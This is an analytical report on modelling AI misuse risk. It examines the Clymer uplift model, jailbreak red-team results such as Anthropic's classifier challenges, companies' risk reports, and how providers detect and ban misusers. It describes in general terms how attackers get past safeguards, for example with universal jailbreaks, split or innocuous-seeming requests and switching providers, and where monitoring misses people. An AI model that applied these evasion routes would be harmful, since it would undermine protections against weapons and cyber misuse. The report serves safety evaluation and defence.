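Beyond that point, the equation for p_post gives unrealistic results. If safeguards multiplied the time by eight, an attacker who worked for a year would have the same 1% chance of success as after six weeks with the unprotected model, and the protected model would appear to prevent attacks. An attacker who found the model that slow would stop using it. Clymer and colleagues set no lower limit, but an analyst can add one by using p_none(t) whenever it is higher than the calculated p_post(t).

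Doubling every attacker's time assumes that evasion adds time to each request. If evasion instead takes one month at the start and no time afterwards, as with a universal jailbreak, attackers who would spend one month make no progress, but those who would spend a year lose only a twelfth of their time. Linear interpolation between the known points on the curve without safeguards then gives 0.153 successes a year and an uplift of 0.110, so these safeguards remove only about a third of the uplift.

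A difference of that size could decide whether a company releases a model. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the uplift is $77 million a year when the time doubles and $110 million with the one-off cost. A developer with a limit of $100 million would release the model in the first case and withhold it in the second. Few developers could make this comparison if they state their limits only in words. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

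Clymer and colleagues warn against relying heavily on such results. They call their own model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details. They still think an uncertain model is usually more useful than none. Developers could respond to the uncertainty by choosing pessimistic inputs throughout, but Clymer and colleagues worry that this would lead to false alarms and needless costs. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise presents the method as one possible way to get from test results to decisions.

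### How long attackers keep going

The distribution f(t) has to come from expert judgement, because nobody has a record of all the people who start a project of this kind. The nearest evidence is about terrorists. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 lone actors in Europe and North America and found that most elements of planning and preparation began months or even years before the attack or arrest. Preparations were shorter in research from the National Institute of Justice, an agency of the US Justice Department. They generally began less than six months before the attack, and right-wing and single-issue terrorists prepared for less time than others.

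Neither finding translates directly into f(t). Schuurman and colleagues call their data on duration suggestive, and where a source gave only a range of dates, they used the earliest likely one, which lengthens the estimates. Their sample also contains no one who gave up early. About three quarters of the 55 carried out an attack, and the authorities arrested the rest at an advanced stage of preparation. Most of the sample chose guns, which take much less work than the projects Clymer and colleagues have in mind.

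These studies measure time in calendar months, but red teams measure it in hours of work. Forty hours of evasion takes one week for a paid tester and eight weeks for someone who works on a plot for five hours a week. An analyst who combines the two sources without converting the units would greatly underestimate how much of an obstacle safeguards are.

In the worked example, moving a tenth of all attempts from one month to twelve raises the remaining uplift from 0.077 to 0.095 successes a year. The share of uplift that safeguards remove stays at about 52%, because doubling the time removes between 50% and 60% of the uplift for every group. A developer comparing two sets of safeguards can therefore sometimes use a rough f(t), but a developer who has to show that risk is below a fixed limit needs a more accurate one.

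### Is time the only thing that changes?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They concede that some are false but believe a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some of the assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

The most important assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires, so releasing it doesn't change the number of attempts, the damage or how much time people are willing to invest. Righetti instead assumes that in the scenario where AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, the yearly chance of an attempt doubles for everyone except people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. If releasing the protected model doubled all attempts in the worked example, there would be 0.240 successes a year. The uplift would be about 0.20, more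 than two and a half times the original 0.077.

A developer could guard against this by using a higher a with the assistant than without it. Raising a in both situations would not be enough, because part of the increase would cancel out in the subtraction. With 20 attempts in both situations, the uplift is only 0.154.

Safeguards could also reduce the number of attempts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the open release of AI systems, includes a share of opportunistic misusers whom safeguards deter entirely, even though sophisticated users can remove the same safeguards. In the worked example, if safeguards deterred all the one-month attackers, the remaining uplift would fall by only 0.010, or 13%, because these attackers rarely succeed anyway.

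The model also has no separate term for expense, though the evasion cost curve reflects what an attacker could buy, because testers get a budget similar to a novice's. This may suit projects limited mainly by the attacker's patience. It suits cybercrime less well, because criminals commit it for profit. Google DeepMind, in a 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, describes its cyber risk modelling in terms of how far AI could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks.

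Two assumptions about attempts distort the estimate less. The first is that a fixed number occur each year, spread evenly over time. An uneven spread doesn't change the yearly average, although it affects how fast a developer has to respond to a new jailbreak. The second is that attempts are independent. Even if they are related, the expected number of successes is still the sum of each attempt's average chance of success, provided those averages are right. The estimate goes wrong when one attacker shares a method with others, because E(r) then falls for all of them.

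### The same requests in the same order

The equation for p_post also depends on attackers making the same requests they would make to an unprotected model, in the same order, and just taking longer. It doesn't account for the obvious alternative of working around the safeguards, for example by asking the protected model only for what is hard to find elsewhere and getting the rest from textbooks.

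If only 18 of the 90 answers the earlier attacker needs are hard to get from other sources, and finding the other 72 takes no longer than asking an unprotected model, the attacker has to evade safeguards for only those 18. At half a day each, evasion takes nine days instead of 45, and the whole project takes 54 days instead of 90. In the worked example, a three-month attacker in this position would have about a 1.7% chance of success, close to the 2% with no safeguards.

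Letting testers choose the order of their requests creates an error in the opposite direction. They can fulfil the easiest requests first, while a real attacker may need a particular answer before anything else is useful. It's unclear which error is larger. Counting requests makes the attacker's progress look too fast if the critical answers are the best protected, and too slow if they resemble ordinary science questions. A developer could reduce the problem by starting testers at different stages of the project and measuring the evasion time for each. Clymer and colleagues suggest this refinement but say it needs more work from threat experts.

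Attackers can also switch to another company's model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, so the evasion time for one model may be far longer than an attacker needs. Switching also complicates the baseline. If a rival's poorly protected model already allows 0.120 successes a year, releasing an equally helpful one may add nothing by this measure. The developer could then report a small uplift mainly because a competitor's safeguards are bad, and better safeguards on its own model would do little to reduce overall risk until the competitor improved its safeguards too.

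The last assumption about requests is that attackers make a fixed number each day and would gain nothing from making more. The developer is supposed to choose a number high enough to be a daily upper limit throughout the project, and experts in the hypothetical safety case put it at three. That is plausible for someone who asks a question, goes to a laboratory and comes back the next day. It is harder to defend when an AI agent can carry out days of work on a single instruction, because the number of requests is then a poor measure of how much help the attacker received.

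### Why novices, and why slow projects?

The model covers people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. This limit makes the red team a usable stand-in for attackers, because a company can hire testers who are better at evading safeguards than most novices and give them at least as much money. It would struggle to assemble a team that reliably outperformed a government's hackers or a wealthy criminal group. Such groups can also divide the work among many people and finish ten months of work in one, so time is a poor measure of how much effort they can manage.

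The safety case covers skilled attackers with a separate claim that the assistant cannot raise risk above the threshold except by helping novices. Expert assessment of capability tests is supposed to support that claim. If the assistant also substantially helps a trained virologist, a low result from the uplift model does not include the risk from that virologist.

The restriction to slow projects is just as important. Clymer and colleagues assume that no one succeeds in less than two weeks, and they expect a developer to need up to a month to correct a deployment that has become too dangerous. An attacker who needs hundreds of answers over several months gives the developer time to find and repair a weakness. But if an attacker needs four answers and each takes half a day of evasion, safeguards add only two days. Nearly anyone serious enough to count as attempting misuse would wait that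 long, and the damage could be complete before the next safeguard test.

The measurement is also less reliable when there are few requests. Lucky and unlucky results partly average out over hundreds of requests, but if there are only four, finding one weakness can take a tester from getting none of them answered to getting all of them answered. The evasion cost curve then shows little more than when that tester happened to find the weakness.

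Some kinds of harm can be pursued in too many ways for any set of requests to represent them all. In such cases, for instance with malware, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could test tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If testers cannot get help even with those, they probably cannot get it with the rest. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem. Their model best fits long, laborious projects, such as the "PPP synthesis" mentioned in the definitions beside their equations, which apparently means making a potential pandemic pathogen.

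## What do safeguard tests show, and how do AI companies use the results?

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results for real safeguards, whereas Clymer and colleagues worked with a hypothetical developer. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's name for a stricter set of protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic applies these protections once it can't rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain such a weapon. The main protection is a set of real-time classifiers.

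### Eight questions and 339 testers

Anthropic challenged the public to get past an early version of these classifiers. Participants had to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader scored each answer against a list of details that an unprotected model usually gives. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

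Four out of 339 is 1.2%. The 339 exclude anyone who failed on the first question, so the share among all participants was probably lower. With so few successes, the result is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 3%.

The share of questions answered indicates how much of a project the model would help with. The time between answers helps to show whether evasion takes effort once or with every request, which made a large difference in the uplift model. The successful testers needed at least three more hours for the last question, even with a method that had worked on the previous seven. Suppose an attacker needs 36 answers and the first eight take 50 hours. The total is 134 hours if each later answer takes three hours (50 + 28 × 3), but it stays at 50 hours if the later answers take no extra effort.

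Real attackers would also have no grader to tell them whether an answer was good enough. The testers relied heavily on theirs, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback. But Anthropic warns that some questions are easier to get answered than others, and an attacker's questions might be the easy ones.

### Block rates

Block rates are cheaper to measure, because testers can replay thousands of requests by computer without hiring anyone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If each of an attacker's tries had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 20 tries would give a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice the tries are not independent, because an attacker gains little by repeating a failed approach and more by learning from each failure. A risk model that uses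 a block rate therefore also needs an estimate of how often attackers try and how similar their tries are.

The share of questions blocked also depends on who wrote them. Before release, the ASL-3 classifiers blocked 64.6% of items from WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and 72.3% from the Virology Capabilities Test. They blocked 100% of items from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning. Anthropic had not expected the classifiers to block everything in the public sets, whose makers left out the most hazardous material. The classifiers also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 altered requests, but all of those came from 25 original questions, so the test covers a much narrower range of requests than its size suggests.

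Another replay test measured how well Anthropic could repair weaknesses. The company took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. It had a language model write variations on the older half, trained a new classifier on them, and tested that classifier on the newer half. The newer prompts' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. But the new classifier also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

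The testers had written all those prompts against the old system and could not adapt them to the new one. The 0.53% therefore measures protection against familiar kinds of attack and probably makes the classifier look stronger than it would be against someone who kept trying. The repair time is more useful for a risk model, because it limits how long an attacker can use a jailbreak after the company learns of it.

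### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts must work to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the effort required for two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports the increase as 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute's testers still broke every system they tried.

Davies reports that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content, so an average over all harmful requests would be a poor estimate for either. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, so an analyst can't assume that the next model will be harder to break just because it is more capable. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute attributes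 most of the differences to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences.

Expert hours need converting to novice hours before they go into the evasion cost curve. If a novice takes ten times as long as an expert, seven hours becomes 70, or 14 weeks at five hours a week. The factor of ten is a guess, and no published test compares experts and novices closely enough to replace it. The institute's seven hours are also not directly comparable with the 50 hours in Anthropic's challenge, because the participants, questions and standard of success were different.

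In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's August 2026 disclosures as showing that the institute was by then much better at finding new jailbreaks in the company's systems than the company's other channels were. One team's record can therefore be a poor guide to how many weaknesses exist.

The overlap between two teams' findings is a better guide to the total number of weaknesses. Suppose bounty hunters find ten weaknesses, the institute finds eight, and two of these are the same. The bounty hunters found a quarter of the institute's eight, so if they also found a quarter of all weaknesses, there are 40 in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easiest weaknesses.

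### How good are the answers?

Someone who gets past the safeguards may still receive worse help than an unprotected model would give. In the public challenge, passing answers contained on average about 69% as many of the listed details as an unprotected model's answers. Anthropic thinks this is largely because testers moved on as soon as they had passed, so the gap depends on when they stopped as well as on how much detail the jailbreaks could obtain. On one of the eight questions, the testers' answers scored higher than the unprotected model's, 4.8 against 4.4.

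In a small trial of how safeguards affect performance on a whole task, Anthropic gave 24 people with a scientific or technical background, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two groups, which scored about the same.

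The jailbreak group had three days instead of two because of technical problems at the start, which should have helped it, if anything. But groups of eight are too small to establish that two scores are equal. A standard test would detect a true difference 80% of the time only if that difference were about one and a half standard deviations. Anthropic also cautions against assuming that the result, which comes from one jailbreak, holds for others.

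The uplift model treats safeguards only as a delay, but poor answers from a jailbroken model also lower the attacker's maximum chance of success. If the jailbroken model were no better than the internet, p_post would equal p_none however long the attacker kept trying.

### When every tester fails

Before the public challenge, Anthropic had 405 invited testers try to get past an early classifier. In more than 3,000 hours of combined effort, none found a universal jailbreak that got most of the questions answered in about as much detail as an unprotected model gives. Statistically, a result like this supports only a fairly modest claim.

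If 60 independent testers each have a chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so if all 60 fail, the 95% upper bound on p is about 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of testers gives approximately the same bound. Sixty failures are consistent with p being zero or 4%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 testers, all failing.

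Even then, the bound only covers another person of the same kind working under the same conditions, not a large population. Sixty failures can't rule out a 1% chance of success per person, and at that rate about ten of 1,000 people who try would succeed.

Test results also depend on how long testers spend. The 405 people spent 3,000 hours in total, or about seven hours each on average, while the four who beat the later version needed at least 33. If 60 testers each fail after ten hours, and the chance of success per hour is constant, the upper bound on the chance that someone succeeds within 100 hours is about 39%.

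The public is also more varied than any team. If Anthropic had picked 60 of its 339 participants at random, it would have had a 46% chance of missing all four who answered every question, and it could then have reported that nobody succeeded. Hiring skilled testers reduces this problem but can introduce another if they are colleagues who think alike. If 60 such testers provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the bound rises from 5% to 26%.

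### The case for ASL-3

Anthropic's standard was to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone obtain a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It did not convert the safeguard test results into a probability of attack, arguing that the weapons risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics".

Anthropic expected an attacker without expertise to work for weeks or months and to need dozens of answers along the way. A jailbreak that worked only briefly, or that made the answers much worse, would be of little use. The attacker would need a universal jailbreak that keeps most of the model's ability, and the red-team results suggest that these are hard to find. If one became public, Anthropic expected to learn of it through its own searches and its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. It then expected to fix the problem,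 often within ten days.

A great deal depends on the assumption about dozens of answers. Anthropic admits that a novice might get a detailed plan in a short session and carry it out without further help, and that it has no confident view on how likely this is. It provisionally leaves such cases out of its main analysis. The public challenge shows how much this matters. If an attacker needs eight answers, four of the 339 testers succeeded. If one answer is enough, all 339 did. (They had an easier time than attackers would, with a grader and no fear of arrest, but this applies equally to both counts.)

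In the argument's only numerical forecast, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. For a patient attacker, this works more like a delay than a 10% to 20% chance of getting through. Suppose a project takes 60 answers and the attacker can use three a day, so they need 20 days of access. That would take about 100 days at one day in five and about 200 at one day in ten, which would stop only people unwilling to wait that long.

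Anthropic also considers six other routes, such as finding a private jailbreak, buying one or stealing the model. It judges each one unlikely but gives no probabilities. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 26%. If it means 1%, the chance is 6%.

Other companies also do not fully link test results to risk. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model, but sets no probability for "sufficiently". Google DeepMind stated in 2025 that linking the difficulty of red-teaming to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model was designed to provide this link.

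### "Very low" in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers known and novel weapons separately. For known weapons, it repeats the ASL-3 argument and adds about nine months of experience. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. More than 100 people a month took part in its bug bounty, which paid up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak, compared with $26,000 in 2025. Bounty hunters and outside red teams had found some jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had fixed all except the latest, though more slowly than it had hoped.

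Nine months without a public jailbreak is encouraging but does not rule out the earlier forecast. By the same rule of three, the 95% upper bound is three jailbreaks in nine months, or four a year. If each stayed available for ten days, there would be a working public jailbreak on 40 days a year, about one day in nine. The bound holds only if Anthropic would notice every public jailbreak. Its failure to find any for sale in private is even weaker evidence, and the company acknowledges that its investigators may not have reached the places where people sell them.

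Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It gave this rating both to the risk its own models add and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, although the second risk could be several times larger.

The capability tests behind this rating do have numerical thresholds. In an earlier trial, novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% when using a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, and 25% with only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Neither score is a probability of success, since every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic says it can't translate such scores into risk because it doesn't know who the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and the tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It cites Righetti's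 GovAI model as preliminary evidence that AI could materially raise the likelihood of attacks, but doesn't adopt the model's probabilities.

The February argument about novel weapons, meaning engineered agents that could do far more damage than Covid-19, rested on the models' limited ability. Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to every relevant use because that could obstruct valuable biological research. It rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the red-team results contributed little to that judgement.

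### "Low" in August, with some numbers

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) changed the threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic judges that its models don't meet the new threshold but accepts that they may give those attackers significant uplift, so they might well have met the old one.

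In the system card for Mythos 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of replacing rare experts, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same judgement about replacing experts for the later Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR objects that much of this assessment may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

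Anthropic also revised its February rating from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its classifiers had not been running on some contractors' conversations. Red-teaming could not have revealed this gap, because red-teamers attack safeguards that are running.

The August edition comes closer to a numerical estimate for novel weapons. The table shows the February account of known weapons alongside the August figures for novel weapons, as Mowshowitz reports them.

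| Part of the estimate | Known weapons, February 2026 | Novel weapons, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Past attacks "rare"; no rate | 1–10% chance for each threat actor |
| Success | Scores for written plans; no probability | 1–10% for each attempt |
| Getting past safeguards | Public universal jailbreaks "rare" | No separate step |
| Use of a finished weapon | No probability | 5–20% per decade |
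| Overall risk | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low"; at the high end, about 2% per decade |

Multiplying the highest values for attempts, success and use gives 0.2%, or one in 500. Multiplying the lowest gives one in 200,000. Anthropic cites an overall range of one in 50 to one in 20,000 per decade, which is ten times higher at both ends. This is consistent with about ten threat actors, although Mowshowitz complains that the number of actors is unclear.

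The single probability of success has to account for technical failure, sabotage by a foreign government and Anthropic's safeguards together, so a reader can't tell how much of it depends on the safeguards.

Mowshowitz considers several of the inputs too low. He would expect many more attempts from states, which are among the possible attackers, if they thought they could succeed. He calls the 5–20% chance of use "crazy low", especially for accidental release, and would put the overall risk higher even without AI. If the chance of an attempt were 30% for each actor and the other inputs stayed at their highest values, the total would be 6% per decade.

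Even within Anthropic's own range, the expected harm varies widely. One estimate the company cited in February puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If an event that costly has a one in 20,000 chance of happening per decade, the expected harm is $80 million a year. At one in 50, it is $32 billion a year. Anthropic expects the worst novel weapons to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19, which would raise both figures at least tenfold. These figures cover the total risk from such weapons, and AI would contribute only part of it.

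## How likely is an AI provider to notice and ban a misuser?

Most safeguard tests measure whether a model answers a harmful request, not whether the provider notices the person who sent it. A risk model needs a separate estimate of the probability of detection because the consequences differ. A blocked request delays an attacker, but an attacker whom the provider notices can lose the account or be arrested. Public evidence on detection consists mainly of ban counts and case studies, which leave out misusers who were never caught.

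### Blocking a request and noticing a person

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Anthropic's model, Claude, refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the developer still used it to build spyware before the company banned the accounts. In two other cases, the biological classifier blocked little of the work of researchers studying venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic banned these researchers' accounts because they used Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

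A blocked request sometimes leads a provider to discover other activity. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. The classifier also blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic's staff still investigated, partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. The investigation found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude.

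News coverage can blur the difference between blocking misuse and preventing it. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company blocked each of the malicious activities it identified. In some of those cases, Claude had helped for weeks before the ban. An analyst who took "blocked" to mean "prevented" would give these attempts a pass-through probability near zero, although the attackers had already got much of what they wanted.

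### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or, in a small subset of cases, refer the case for a longer investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Providers also share what they learn with other companies, usually after a ban.

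Some cases drop out at each step from automated detection to a police report. Suppose automated systems flag 80% of misusers, reviewers recognise and ban 75% of those, and the company reports to the police a tenth of the people it bans. Then 60% of misusers lose their accounts and 6% are reported. A risk modeller could use either figure, depending on what they assume a ban achieves.

The published figures come from different points in the sequence. The figures in the table are from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

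| Step | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Account banned | 11.4 million (Anthropic) | January–June 2026 |
| Ban reversed on appeal | 42,000 out of 398,000 appeals (Anthropic) | January–June 2026 |
| Network disrupted and publicly described | More than 40 (OpenAI) | February 2024–October 2025 |
| Report to the US child-protection clearing house | 126,597 (OpenAI); 15,079 (Anthropic) | January–June 2026 |
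| Referral to the police | More than 200 (OpenAI) | July–September 2026 |

The 11.4 million bans are about eight times the 1.45 million reported in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) for the previous half-year. That figure was double the 690,000 reported in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) for the half-year before. The increase could mean more users, more misuse, better detection or stricter enforcement. The total covers breaches of any of the company's policies, including its rules on where people may use Claude. It also counts accounts rather than people, and one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a network of 5,380. It is therefore impossible to calculate the number of attempts at misuse from the number of bans.

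Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistakes. Users appealed 3.5% of Anthropic's bans, and about 11% of those appeals succeeded, so the company reversed 0.4% of all bans. If 11% of all bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

Child-safety reports are a poor guide to how well providers detect other misuse. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded files against a database of known illegal material, and no such database exists for attack plans.

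Threat reports mostly describe individual operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of banned accounts without saying how many accounts each contained. Anthropic refers to a Google report on attempts to copy AI models and a Microsoft report on a malware campaign.

Rijo points out that the police referral figure has no baseline. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals in three months is at most about one per million users. Those referrals could cover most of the dangerous users or very few of them. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). If the report included the number of flags, reviews and bans as well as referrals, outsiders could at least see how many cases drop out at each stage.

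A provider's decision to call the police can matter more than detecting the misuse. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He later pleaded guilty.

But detection did not stop the person who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that an automated system had flagged the attacker's account and a human had reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary said the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules. A model that counts every detected attempt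 as stopped would be wrong in this case.

OpenAI made the same choice on a larger scale that summer. It banned users who had asked ChatGPT about bioweapons and poisons, but it did not notify the authorities. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that ChatGPT had answered many of these questions, some accurately enough to be deadly in the view of experts. OpenAI told the Journal that it reports cases it considers credible, real-world dangers. Most of the questions were about poisons, and there is no public evidence of how many of the people asking meant to use the answers.

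### How long misuse ran before the ban

Anthropic's case studies give some idea of how much an attacker can do before a provider acts.

| Activity | How long it ran | What happened before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Planning experiments on bird flu | Several weeks | Thousands of messages on study design and data analysis |
| Hacking European political groups and their suppliers | A month | Access to at least 14 organisations and theft of 12–26 gigabytes |
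| Follow-on attacks by members of an extortion group | About three weeks | Break-in at a French retail chain, among other attacks |
| Writing software for a Russian drone swarm | Three and a half months at most | Code loaded onto real hardware |
| Drafting a grant application on poxviruses | About an hour | A complete application |

The number of weeks that misuse goes unnoticed is a poor measure of the harm. The bird flu researcher's project was the longer of the two virus projects in the table, but classifiers blocked the work on Anthropic's better models. This left the researcher with only the weakest models, so the unnoticed weeks were less useful, and the company judged the uplift to be limited.

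Fast detection matters more for cyberattacks, some of which took two or three hours from first access to major theft. Suppose a provider's monitoring takes three weeks on average to notice a misuser, with a constant detection rate. It would notice 99% of projects that last three months but only 0.6% of those that last three hours. To stop the short ones, a provider has to block requests as they arrive.

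Taking the three weeks directly from the cases would be a mistake, however. Caught cases would average three weeks if a monitor found every misuser in that average time, but also if it found half of them in that time and never found the rest. The average therefore measures only how quickly a provider finds the misusers it is able to find.

Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases to publish, and describes them as untypical. It thinks that people who state a harmful purpose openly are often unsophisticated, which suggests that a random sample of caught users would contain a larger share of careless people than the published cases do. Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests is harder to detect.

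### Estimating the number nobody saw

The analyst doesn't know how many people attempted misuse, so the number caught isn't enough to calculate the probability of detection. With 50 caught, the probability is 91% if 55 people tried and 1% if 5,000 did. The analyst can't tell which is right from information about the 50, however detailed it is.

Two detectors that work separately can provide an estimate, by the method already applied to undiscovered jailbreaks. Suppose one detector finds 40 misusers, another finds 30, and 12 people are on both lists. The first detector found 12 of the second one's 30, or 40%, so its own 40 finds imply a total of 100:

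40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different people, so both detectors missed the other 42 of the estimated 100 misusers. The first detector has a 40% chance of detecting a misuser, the second has a 30% chance, and together they have a 58% chance. Because so few people are on both lists, small chance differences in the overlap can change the estimate substantially. An overlap of 9 would give a total of 133 misusers, and an overlap of 15 would give 80.

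The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is rarely true. Suppose another 200 misusers are so skilled that neither detector ever finds them. The lists would still contain 40, 30 and 12 names, and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 300 and the combined detection probability 19% instead of 58%. The method estimates only how many catchable people the detectors missed by chance, so it leaves out anyone whom neither could have caught.

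Tips between detectors cause the same kind of error. If the second detector found 6 of the 12 shared names only because the first one passed them on, it found only 24 names independently, 6 of which were also on the first detector's list. The estimate rises to 40 × 24 / 6, or 160. Providers often exchange information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. A provider using this method would have to record who noticed each case first.

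By contrast, detectors that look for different things make the formula greatly overestimate the total. For example, a team that searches only for malware and a team that searches only for biological misuse will have almost no names in common. Using two AI companies is more promising, because OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may use several companies' models in one operation. But the companies would have to match people across their records, and the estimate would cover only people who use both services.

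A single provider could create a second detector by examining a random sample of accounts in depth. Anthropic did something similar when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not report how many of the worrying efforts its normal monitoring had already flagged, which is the number that would be useful for a risk model.

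A provider can measure its detection rate with planted test accounts because it knows how many there are. It could have testers imitate misusers, using safe substitutes for the dangerous content, without telling the monitoring staff. If the staff notice 36 of 60 such accounts, the estimated detection probability for that kind of behaviour is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 71%. The test also shows how long detection takes, and whether the missed accounts were never flagged or were flagged but then passed by human reviewers.

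A test with planted accounts measures only how well a provider detects the behaviour that the testers imitate. The provider would need separate sets of accounts for careless and skilled attackers, and it might find that it notices 60% of the careless ones and 10% of the skilled ones. Planted accounts could still expose gaps that a red team would miss, such as the one in Anthropic's coverage of its contractors.

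### Ten misusers among ten million users

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10 million users are planning an attack. A monitor that flags 90% of such users and 0.1% of everyone else will flag 9 of the 10, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged users is planning an attack.

Someone then has to read the flagged conversations. At ten minutes each, 10,000 flags take about 1,700 hours, close to a year of full-time work for one person. If the monitor raises that many flags every month, the provider needs about a dozen people to handle this one kind of harm among 10 million users. ChatGPT has far more users than that. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

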